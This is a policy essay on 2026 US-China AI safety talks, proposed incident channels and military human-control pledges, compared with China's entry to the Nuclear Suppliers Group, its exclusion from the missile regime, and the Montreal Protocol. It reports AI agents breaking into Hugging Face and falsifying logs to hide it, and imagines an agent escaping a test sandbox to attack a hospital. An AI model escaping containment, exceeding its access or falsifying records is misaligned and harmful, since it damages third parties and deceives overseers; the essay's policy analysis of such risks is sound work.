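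The dialogue is the best available evidence of what the US and China would accept from each other. It isn't a club, because neither government has to meet a safety rule to take part.

### Three summits, with two accounts of each

The two governments had held formal AI talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led those talks for the United States and treated AI as a security risk to manage, while China seemed to want them mainly to steady the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks.

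Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and confirmed aboard Air Force One that AI guardrails had been on the agenda, The Next Web reported. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covers aircraft, beef and rare earths, does not mention AI. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said at a briefing that the two countries had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

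Trade negotiators then took over much of the work, according to an analysis from Fudan University that cites Reuters. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations in September, shortly before Xi went to Washington (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It helps that the trade teams meet often, but a tariff dispute could now stop the AI talks too, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

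The Chinese and U.S. accounts of the September summit nearly match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. In its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House lists the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence" and claims that Xi agreed to the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, though the difference in wording probably matters little.

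The accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November differ more. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The only new agreement in that report is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The White House had not published an account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times).

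The American version came from interviews and a press conference the next day. Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he didn't say what the guardrails would cover or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xinhua's report doesn't mention guardrails, so only Washington claimed a new agreement on AI in November, whereas the agreement in May had been announced only by Beijing. Each government can more easily drop the agreement it left out of its own account.

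It is also unclear whether officials held the exchange they had promised for November. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That meeting would be an obvious occasion to put something in writing.

### Human control of military decisions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the day after the summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called the understanding one of the main achievements of the trip. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but the Chinese report doesn't mention military decisions.

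The idea had a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional war, which would be a real advance if both governments interpreted it the same way.

The wording is vague. An officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is "involved", and a drone that picks its own target may not count as a "major" operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because an outside observer can't tell whether software or a general launched a missile.

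Both militaries also have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge, so the promise probably restricts them little in peacetime. The promise would matter most in a crisis, when a government might be tempted to hand decisions to AI for fear that the other side's AI would act faster.

### How an incident channel would work

Each of the September texts devotes one sentence to the incident channel. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

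Each government can warn the other only about AI incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents. China's existing requirement to report serious cybersecurity incidents would cover many break-ins by AI agents. The United States has no federal equivalent for frontier AI, and reports under California's law go to the state rather than to the federal officials who would be in contact with China.

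The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to report only incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and each time a government would be disclosing a failure to a rival. Under Chan's, the governments might report nothing until serious harm had occurred. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and neither government has answered.

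Staffing depends partly on the kind of incident. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. In China that might be CnAISDA, its counterpart to the safety institutes, though CnAISDA would need staff and some authority over companies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

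### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can find security holes. On a Friday night, the agent escapes the test environment, breaks into a Chengdu hospital's network and locks staff out of patient records. By morning the hospital knows the attack came from American IP addresses, but Chinese investigators can't tell whether the attacker was a stray agent, a criminal or the US government.

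If the channel worked, the company would discover the escape and tell Washington. Officials there would decide that a disabled hospital was serious enough to report, and they would tell Beijing when the attack began, which addresses the agent used and whether the company had shut it down. Beijing would pass this to the hospital, which could block the addresses and start restoring its records. Chinese leaders would also have a reason to wait before retaliating.

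The first problem is likely to be that the company doesn't know its agents are responsible. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A similar delay would leave the hospital without an explanation for most of a week. The channel should therefore also let the victim's government ask questions, so that it doesn't have to wait for the developer's government to call.

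Beijing might not believe the message either, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. The claim would be more convincing if it included details Chinese investigators could check, such as an address they hadn't found yet, or if it arrived before the hospital noticed anything. But the most convincing details might also reveal how the agent got in, which Washington would be reluctant to share.

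If an AI agent running on a Chinese model attacked a hospital in Ohio, Beijing might have nothing to report. Leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the person running the agent could be in a third country, and the developer would have no logs of what it did. Beijing could still use the channel to say it had no information, but it couldn't give a warning.

A political crisis could also shut down the channel when the risk of misunderstanding was highest. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication, and the two militaries plan to sign a memorandum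 on it. Triolo thought an AI channel could stay useful when tensions rise, depending on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

### What each government refuses

Neither government has agreed to slow down. Bessent has said the United States cannot pause because China will not. Trump has opposed global rules on AI and has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead. Even after announcing the joint guardrails, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

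Beijing has likewise rejected calls to slow AI development, while asking for more cooperation. According to Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*, Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Xi's remark sounds as much like a request to lift export controls as an offer to work on safety.

Taken literally, Bessent's reason for refusing to pause would disappear if China paused too and the United States could verify it. Neither government seems to have publicly offered the other a verified joint pause, which would favor the United States by leaving it ahead. Global Times raised a similar objection to nuclear talks between China, Russia and the United States, calling them neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. Beijing might well object to an AI pause on the same grounds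 for as long as it is behind.

The United States and China also differ over who else should take part. Trump's guardrails are for "the two of us", while China wants the UN to have the main role. A club would need both countries to let a wider group have some say over their developers, and nothing agreed in 2026 suggests that they would.

Beijing kept talking after Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so it evidently doesn't make access to chips a condition for discussing safety. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage. China has accepted that arrangement so far, but it has only had to talk, and it might ask for much more before letting anyone inspect a laboratory.

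### Close to the limit, or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He argued that any agreement on AI is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University didn't expect summits to change America's decision to compete with China.

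Others expected little from the talks at first but thought they could lead to more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. After the September summit, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) cited analysts who valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

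These views are compatible, because even if this is the most the two governments can manage this year, it may help them do more later. The events of 2026 support McGuire's view slightly more. The leaders moved quickly by diplomatic standards, from agreeing to talk, to agreeing on a channel, to Trump's announcement of guardrails, but no step required either government to change how any company develops AI. The incident channel could be the exception, because making it work would probably require both governments to make their developers report serious incidents. A safety club might set the same condition for its members. A federal reporting rule in the United States, or a Chinese rule that covered dangerous test results, would be better evidence of progress than another summit.

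Chan suggested that Trump had more room to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If so, American interest could fade as China catches up, which is when both countries would have the most dangerous systems to discuss.

### What safety talks could give away

Some knowledge about making AI safe also helps make it more capable, so either government could lose an advantage by sharing it in the talks. For example, researchers developed the method of training models on human ratings of their answers partly to make models do what people want, but it also helped turn them into commercial products.

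How much a conversation gives away depends a good deal on its subject. The sorting below is a rough judgement.

| Subject | What a rival could learn | Amount given away |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and lists of risks | Which dangers the other government worries about | Very little |
| Exercises with invented incidents | How the other side would respond in a crisis | Little |
| Warnings about real incidents | What a model did and where its developer's controls failed | Some, depending on the detail |
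| Tests for dangerous capabilities | How to bring out the capability, and how strong the other side's models are | A lot, if they share questions and methods |
| Training methods that make models easier to control | How to build a more reliable and useful model | Potentially a lot |

Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could be harmless or quite revealing, depending on what they share. Each government could explain when its developers test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and what result would stop a release, without disclosing the test questions or the techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

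Protecting model weights is awkward to discuss because each country suspects the other of stealing them. General security advice would help both countries keep dangerous models from criminals, but a detailed account of a laboratory's defences would also help spies get in. China has as much reason to worry about that as the United States.

The harm from a leak also depends on how long the secret would have lasted. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, many leaked American methods would reach them only somewhat earlier than they would have anyway. That is a small loss if the main danger is an accident or a terrorist with a powerful model, but a large one if a few months' lead could decide a war. Bessent seems closer to the second view, since he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

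The Carnegie Endowment argued for talks just before the May summit. It expected Chinese models to soon match the hacking abilities of the leading American ones and pose comparable risks to people anywhere. By this argument, the United States benefits when Chinese developers get better at testing and controlling their models, even if they learn some of it from Americans. The argument is strong for sharing testing standards and incident warnings, but weaker for sharing training methods, because those would also make Chinese models more useful to the Chinese military.

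## The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admitted China, and the missile regime, which did not

In the 2026 talks, neither government had to change its conduct to get a seat. China faced a harder test in 2004, when it applied to two groups of states that limit exports of weapons technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) admitted it in May. In October the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) failed to agree on admitting it, and China is still not a member. Because the two decisions concerned the same government and came only five months apart, they offer an unusually close comparison of inclusion and exclusion.

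### What the two groups control

A few nuclear exporters formed the NSG after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. It now has 48 members, which agree on two lists of goods. One covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants. Members should sell these to a country without recognised nuclear weapons only if it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear facilities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. The other list covers industrial goods that could also help a weapons programme.

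The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members should almost never export these, and should never export the factories that make them. Looser rules apply to many components.

Neither group is based on a treaty. Members write the rules into their own laws and decide for themselves which exports to license. Both groups make every decision, including whom to admit, by consensus. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no procedure for verifying that members comply.

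Members vote on the rules, receive intelligence about suspicious buyers and learn which sales other members have refused. They get no right to one another's technology, so for China the commercial benefits would have to come from separate deals with Washington.

### How China qualified for the nuclear group

China had a poor record on nuclear proliferation. Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) cites a US intelligence estimate that China had exported nuclear materials without IAEA inspections since 1981, mainly to earn foreign currency. China also gave Pakistan a nuclear warhead design in the mid-1980s, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*.

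China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty forbids China from helping other states obtain nuclear weapons but lets it keep its own.

Washington could offer China nuclear trade in return for further steps against proliferation. The two governments had concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but American companies could not export under it until the president certified that China's conduct on proliferation was good enough. For over a decade, no president did. In *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, Wolf (2004), who ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department, told Congress that American officials had suggested in 1994 that certain steps by China might bring the agreement into operation.

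One step was to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, a smaller group of nuclear exporters. China chose the committee, which did not require full-scope safeguards. China was supplying a reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and Pakistan would not open its whole nuclear programme to inspectors.

In 1997 China joined the committee, issued nuclear export controls and publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection. It added controls on dual-use goods in 1998. American negotiators had suggested that China save time by using the NSG's list, which already existed in Chinese. The Chinese negotiators replied that they couldn't just copy other people's work, but the list they published matched the NSG's down to the indentations. The cooperation agreement finally came into operation, also in 1998.

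China took six more years to join the NSG. In 2002, and again in late 2003, its officials asked how the group treated existing contracts. A "grandfather clause" let new members complete deals they had made before joining. Wolf correctly took the questions as a sign that China was serious about joining, but they were also a warning about what it would do afterwards.

When China applied in January 2004, it promised to make full-scope safeguards a condition of its nuclear exports. According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, some American officials privately opposed its entry, including John Bolton, then an under secretary of state. Wolf also had to explain why Washington hadn't first demanded better conduct on missiles and chemicals. He answered that last-minute demands would achieve nothing on those subjects and would end cooperation on nuclear exports.

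### More reactors for Pakistan

China announced about three weeks before joining that it would build a second reactor at Chashma. The grandfather clause allowed this, and members knew about the plan when they voted. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that, according to people present, China also told members it would sell Pakistan no power reactors beyond the two at Chashma.

By 2010 China was preparing to supply Pakistan with two more reactors. Beijing argued that a contract it negotiated with Pakistan in 2003 covered them, while other governments understood the exemption to cover only the first two, according to a report quoted by NDTV. At the NSG's annual meeting that year, several members asked China to explain. Chinese officials gave vague assurances that their exports would follow the guidelines, and the other members could not agree on a response.

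The Congressional Research Service now counts five reactors at Chashma that China has built or plans to build, and the United States still maintains that only the first two complied with the rules. Pakistan's supporters disagree. A commentary in The Express Tribune cites IAEA inspections of the power reactors, along with a 1986 cooperation agreement and later deals that all predate China's membership. The inspections reduce the danger that Pakistan will use these reactors for weapons, but they don't meet the NSG's condition, which covers all of a country's nuclear facilities.

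American policy made it harder to object to China's reactor sales to Pakistan. In 2005 the United States agreed to supply civilian nuclear technology to India, which, like Pakistan, kept some facilities closed to inspectors, and in 2008 it persuaded the NSG to grant India an exemption. Arms Control Law's *Nuclear Chickens Come Home to Roost in South Asia* (2013) argues that this left China feeling free to depart from the group's standards. The India deal probably helped China defend the sales but can't fully explain them, because Pakistani officials said in April 2005, three months before the deal, that China wanted to build more reactors.

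### India and the consensus rule

India applied to join the NSG in 2016. China insisted that members first agree on how to treat applicants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never signed. India could not enter without China's consent, and some other members also had doubts. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group rejected both India and Pakistan because they are outside the treaty.

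India joined the MTCR, where China had no vote, in the same year. This is fairly good evidence that China's membership of the NSG kept India out of that group, although the MTCR does not have the same history with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

It is less clear whether China's veto harmed nonproliferation. A group that wants states to sign the treaty has a reason to keep out those that refuse. China's position would be more convincing if it had not supplied reactors to Pakistan, which hasn't signed either.

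Other countries have used the consensus rule in similar ways. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* records that Italy blocked India's application to the MTCR in 2015. Russia was reluctant to let Estonia and Lithuania into the NSG in 2004. The NSG has continued to function since admitting China. It has admitted Croatia, Iceland, Mexico and Serbia, and has tightened its rules on technology for enriching uranium. The MTCR has added only India since 2004, and SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, described its members as apparently deadlocked over new admissions.

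### The missile regime's refusal

China first promised to abide by the missile regime's rules in 1991–92 and repeated the promise in October 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. But the United States continued to penalise Chinese companies for selling missile technology, and in November 2000 Beijing made a more specific pledge not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons.

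In return, the State Department agreed to discuss letting China launch more American satellites, which was a profitable business. The offer lasted less than a year. In September 2001, after finding that a Chinese company had transferred missile technology to Pakistan despite the pledge, the United States barred satellite exports to China for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

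In August 2002, while preparing for a summit with President Bush, China published the missile export controls it had promised. The Arms Control Association found the control list virtually identical to the missile regime's. But Chinese officials applied it weakly, taking a narrow view of which dual-use goods had military uses, especially when the buyer was in a country such as Iran. In May 2004 China announced fines on two companies for breaking its missile rules. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, this was the first time it had made such penalties public.

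These steps did not win China admission. After the members met in Seoul that October, an American official said they doubted that Beijing would live up to the regime's standards. "They're not there yet," the official told Arms Control Today in *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. The United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies in the preceding weeks. In 2005 the members declined to take up the application again, though Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge China's progress.

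*China and the MTCR* (2021) quotes a Global Times account in which China says it has held five rounds of dialogue with the regime. China's application was still officially under review in 2026, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. The regime does not offer observer status, so China has not been able to attend meetings while it waits.

Since the refusal, Chinese companies have continued to supply missile programmes abroad. The State Department reported that in 2018 they sold controlled items to Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. In 2022 it asked Beijing to stop a number of transfers, but most cases remained unresolved. In April 2026 it called entities in China the main source of a range of goods for Iran's ballistic missiles. US officials don't accuse the Chinese government of making these sales itself. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official,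 argued in 2017 that the government's failure over 20 years to put enough effort into stopping such sales had become a choice.

### What changed before and after 2004

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile regime |
|---|---|---|
| China's main steps before the decision | Joined the treaty and the Zangger Committee; adopted export controls in 1997–98 | Made pledges in the 1990s and 2000; adopted export controls in 2002 |
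| What Washington offered | Nuclear trade, which it allowed from 1998 | Talks on satellite launches, which it dropped in 2001 |
| Decision in 2004 | Admitted | No consensus |
| Government's conduct since | Supplied disputed reactors to Pakistan; opposed India's entry | No longer sells complete missiles |
| Companies' conduct since | Some transfers to nuclear programmes | Frequent transfers to missile programmes |

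In both fields, China's largest improvements came before the groups decided whether to admit it. China sharply reduced its nuclear and missile transfers in the 1990s and had most of its export laws in place by the end of 2002. Neither joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group nor failing to join the missile regime seems to have produced another change of that size.

Zaborsky had argued that exclusion would encourage Beijing to keep selling missile technology, while membership would support the reforms and prevent backsliding. He was partly right, since sales of components continued. But China did not resume selling complete missiles, so it kept at least some of its restraint after being refused membership.

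Recent US sanctions on Chinese entities mostly concern missiles, but China's exclusion from the missile regime may not be the reason. The Congressional Research Service's main list of these penalties has eight entries between June 2023 and May 2025, seven concerning missiles and one concerning Pakistan's nuclear programme. Wolf told Congress in 2004, when China belonged to neither group, that the vast majority of sanctions cases already involved missiles and chemicals. The members may have admitted China where its conduct was already better. Missile parts may also be harder to police than reactors, because many have ordinary industrial uses and many companies can make them.

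The sanctions are an incomplete record because they show only what American intelligence noticed and Washington chose to punish in public. As of 2005, China did not publish how many export licences it refused or how many violations it prosecuted, and it relied mainly on foreign intelligence to find illegal sales. A year with few sanctions could mean that Chinese companies broke the rules less often, hid their sales better or escaped punishment because relations with Washington had improved.

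Two decisions about one country are too few to settle whether inclusion works. They are better evidence about how to bargain before admission and what to put in the rules.

### Conditions, exemptions and votes

The nuclear bargain worked partly because Washington asked for things both sides could check, such as publishing a control list or joining a committee, and then allowed the trade it had held back. The first progress was only in written rules, but those rules gave later complaints a basis in Chinese law. An AI safety club could similarly withhold its benefits until a law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities takes effect.

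The missile regime asked for effective enforcement of export controls, which was more important and harder to define. MTCR's *Membership* explains that members consider this when judging an applicant, but it gives no measure of success. Members were right to care about enforcement, since China's laws already matched theirs and the sales continued. But Beijing had no way to know how much enforcement would be enough, or whether Washington would ever accept it. Members could have asked China to publish licence refusals and prosecutions for two years and to answer each foreign tip within a month, and if it had declined, they would have had useful evidence about its willingness to enforce its controls.

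They could also have made membership more valuable. Zaborsky noted that Brazil joined the missile regime hoping for space technology, but Washington then pressed it to curb its rocket programme. By contrast, treaties with trade penalties for non-members, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, lift those penalties when a country joins.

The reactor dispute shows how damaging an exemption can be. The NSG let China finish existing contracts without specifying in a binding text which ones qualified. An AI club would face claims for similar exemptions from developers that had begun training a model before their country joined. It could require each applicant to publish a complete list of exempt models, with an end date for each exemption, and treat any unlisted model as a new project.

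As a member, China could also block any collective response to its own sales. Wolf had assured Congress that China would not cause trouble over its nuclear customers, as Russia had over India, because this was "not an issue for China". The prediction was strange, since Chinese officials had just spent two years asking about the grandfather clause, and it failed within six years.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests making some decisions by a majority or two-thirds vote. For an AI club, the most useful change would be to stop members from voting on their own compliance. New members could also wait a few years before voting on admissions. Both rules would have to apply to everyone, and Washington might dislike them as much as Beijing would, since a veto protects the United States too.

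### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Both groups restrict what members sell to other countries but not what they build for themselves, so China could join the NSG without giving up any warheads. An AI safety club would ask China to test, delay or even cancel models that its own companies and perhaps its army wanted. China's willingness to accept export rules in 2004 is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own AI development.

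The precedent fits better where a club controls exports. Members might agree to supply advanced chips only to states with adequate safety rules, much as NSG members supply reactors only under inspection. China would be worth admitting as a seller, because states refused by the other members could otherwise buy Chinese chips. Export rules would do little to limit the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

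Breaches of an AI club's rules might also be harder to see and more urgent. A nuclear reactor takes years to build and satellites can see the work, yet the NSG's members still failed to agree on what to do about Chashma. A developer could train a dangerous model in an ordinary data centre in months. A club that needed every member's consent to respond, including the offender's, would probably act too late.

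Finally, Beijing may value Washington's offer less now than it did in the 1990s, when China wanted American nuclear technology enough to rewrite its export laws to get it. In 2026 China held up hundreds of thousands of American chips in Hong Kong.

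## The Montreal Protocol and climate clubs, where penalties end on joining

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalises states just for staying outside, which neither export group did. Its members restrict trade in those chemicals with non-members, and since 1990 they have also helped poorer members pay for the phase-out. China refused the original terms but joined in 1991, once the treaty promised this help.

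### A trade ban with a way out

The ozone layer protects people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and foams, damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, so a country that kept using them could free-ride on those that gave them up.

To discourage this, members agreed to the trade rules in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, which banned imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing the listed products from non-members.

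Members could exempt a non-member from the trade ban if it submitted its data and they found that it fully complied with the controls. The 1987 text, also published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, already allowed this for imports. The penalty therefore depended on a country's conduct, as it would in a club with conditional admission.

Members also had to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals, but the rule exempted equipment for recovering or destroying them. An AI club could similarly refuse to sell chips to outsiders while still giving them tools for testing models.

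### What China held out for

Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, used interviews with officials to reconstruct how Beijing decided whether to join. The State Planning Commission opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, favoured joining because treaty members would not buy Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs. The ministries eventually agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

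China had the bargaining power to insist on its terms because it made and used more ozone-depleting chemicals than any other developing country, and its use could grow quickly. In 1989 it proposed an international fund and lobbied for one with India.

Members meeting in London in June 1990 agreed to create the fund. It was to have up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). China announced that week that it intended to join, and it acceded on 14 June 1991, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

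Developing countries also got more time. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay the controls by ten years. The article makes their compliance depend on the promised money and technology. If the help is inadequate, a country can report that it is unable to comply, and members cannot begin proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

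Zhao and Ortolano considered the fund the main reason China joined and complied. The timing supports them, since China announced its decision as soon as it had secured the money. But the trade ban gave the ministry responsible for refrigerators its best argument for joining. The import ban had been in force for only six months by then, so the prospect of losing export markets probably mattered more than any sales already lost.

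The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund has so far granted $4.5 billion to 144 countries. One award offered China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs, another group of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*.

Paying for reductions can reward exaggeration. Chinese industrial ministries had a reason to overstate how much of the controlled chemicals their factories used, because higher figures could bring in more money. A fund that paid states to cancel dangerous AI projects would have a worse problem, because a state might start a project just to be paid to stop it.

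In 1996 China produced 94 percent more ozone-depleting chemicals than its own target allowed. The central government had not involved the local environmental bureaus that normally enforce its rules, and many of the more than 1,000 small foam makers didn't know about the restrictions. It brought in the bureaus from 1997, and by the end of 1999 China had met the treaty's first binding limits.

### How outsiders caught the CFC-11 emissions

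The treaty's worst known breach also seems to have involved insulating foam, which manufacturers used to make with CFC-11. A ban on making CFC-11 had applied worldwide since 2010, so emissions should have kept falling. But NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that they had risen.

The increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year from 2013. Old appliances could have released that much only if people had scrapped some 13 million large refrigerators every year, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. The treaty's technical panel thought secret new production was more likely, but didn't say where.

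In 2019, a second team, led by Matt Rigby and Sunyoung Park, traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Nature Asia. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* put that at 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

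The researchers didn't need China's consent because the gas drifted to instruments in South Korea and Japan. The Korean station, Gosan, is on an island about 500 kilometres north-east of Shanghai and usually gets wind from the north-west, as *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* explains. The instruments recorded a spike whenever polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team then used weather data to work out where the air had come from, a method described in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

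Outsiders could trace the source to a few provinces but not to an industry or a factory. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. By 2019, eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly below their level before the rise.

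The trade ban explains little of this. It applies to states outside the treaty, so it gave members no automatic penalty to use against China. Beijing probably acted to protect its reputation, and perhaps its future grants. An AI club whose only penalty ended when a state joined would have the same weakness, so it would need a separate penalty for members that cheat.

Monitoring doesn't always lead to full compliance, either. Eastern China's emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the treaty now covers, fell from about 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, but global emissions still didn't match what governments had promised (*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*).

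Scientists took about six years from the start of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to name the region responsible. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but an AI club would need to know where a violation came from within weeks. It would also need other means of verification, because training a model gives off nothing that a foreign monitoring station could sample.

### Who has to start a climate club

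No climate club has used trade penalties on the scale Nordhaus proposed, so the evidence on how one might grow comes from simulations. An agent-based study in the *British Journal of Political Science* simulates 141 actors, counting the EU as one. A few enthusiastic states start the club, and every member must spend at least 1 percent of its GDP on cutting emissions. The others join only if they expect to gain more than they spend.

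Members can attract others by giving one another trade preferences and by promising to cut their own emissions further if a particular country joins. The table gives the main results. Its first column measures the trade preferences by how much they would add to each member's GDP in a club of just the United States and the EU.

| Trade benefit | Without conditional promises | With conditional promises |
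|---|---|---|
| None | Most clubs collapse, and none attracts anyone | China joins two of the clubs |
| 0.3% of GDP | China joins every club it didn't start | Most clubs also attract India or the United States |
| 0.6% | The EU attracts China, India and Indonesia | Clubs cover about 80 percent of world emissions |
| 0.75% | Most clubs attract every country | Every club attracts every country |

The United States or the EU could sometimes start a lasting climate club alone, while China could do so only with conditional promises. But China was the easiest large country to recruit, because it produces a large share of emissions and is fairly vulnerable to climate change.

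The study assumes that any state willing to pay the fee may join, so it can't show how a closed club would perform. But it suggests that a club that refused China would lose the member most likely to attract others, because each new member increases the trade benefits for the next, and China was usually the first large country to join.

This is less encouraging for AI than it looks. The study assumes that members keep their promises, and accounting for past military disputes makes deals harder to reach, mainly because of China's disputes with the United States and India. Rivalry over AI would presumably hinder deals even more.

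### Asking less of a second tier

In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) tried to make a small club useful without persuading every country to join. In his model, the United States and the EU form a first tier and set themselves a high carbon price. Everyone else must charge at least 43 percent of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. This gives the first tier a reason to raise its own price, because other countries then have to raise theirs too.

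With no club, countries make 7 percent of the emissions cuts that would be best for the world. An ordinary club of the United States and the EU raises this to 9 percent, and the tiered club raises it to 32 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the tiered design, because Iverson doesn't allow the ordinary club to recruit new members. He also cites an estimate by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour that a club with the United States, the EU and China at its core could reach 68 percent, which suggests how much a committed China could add.

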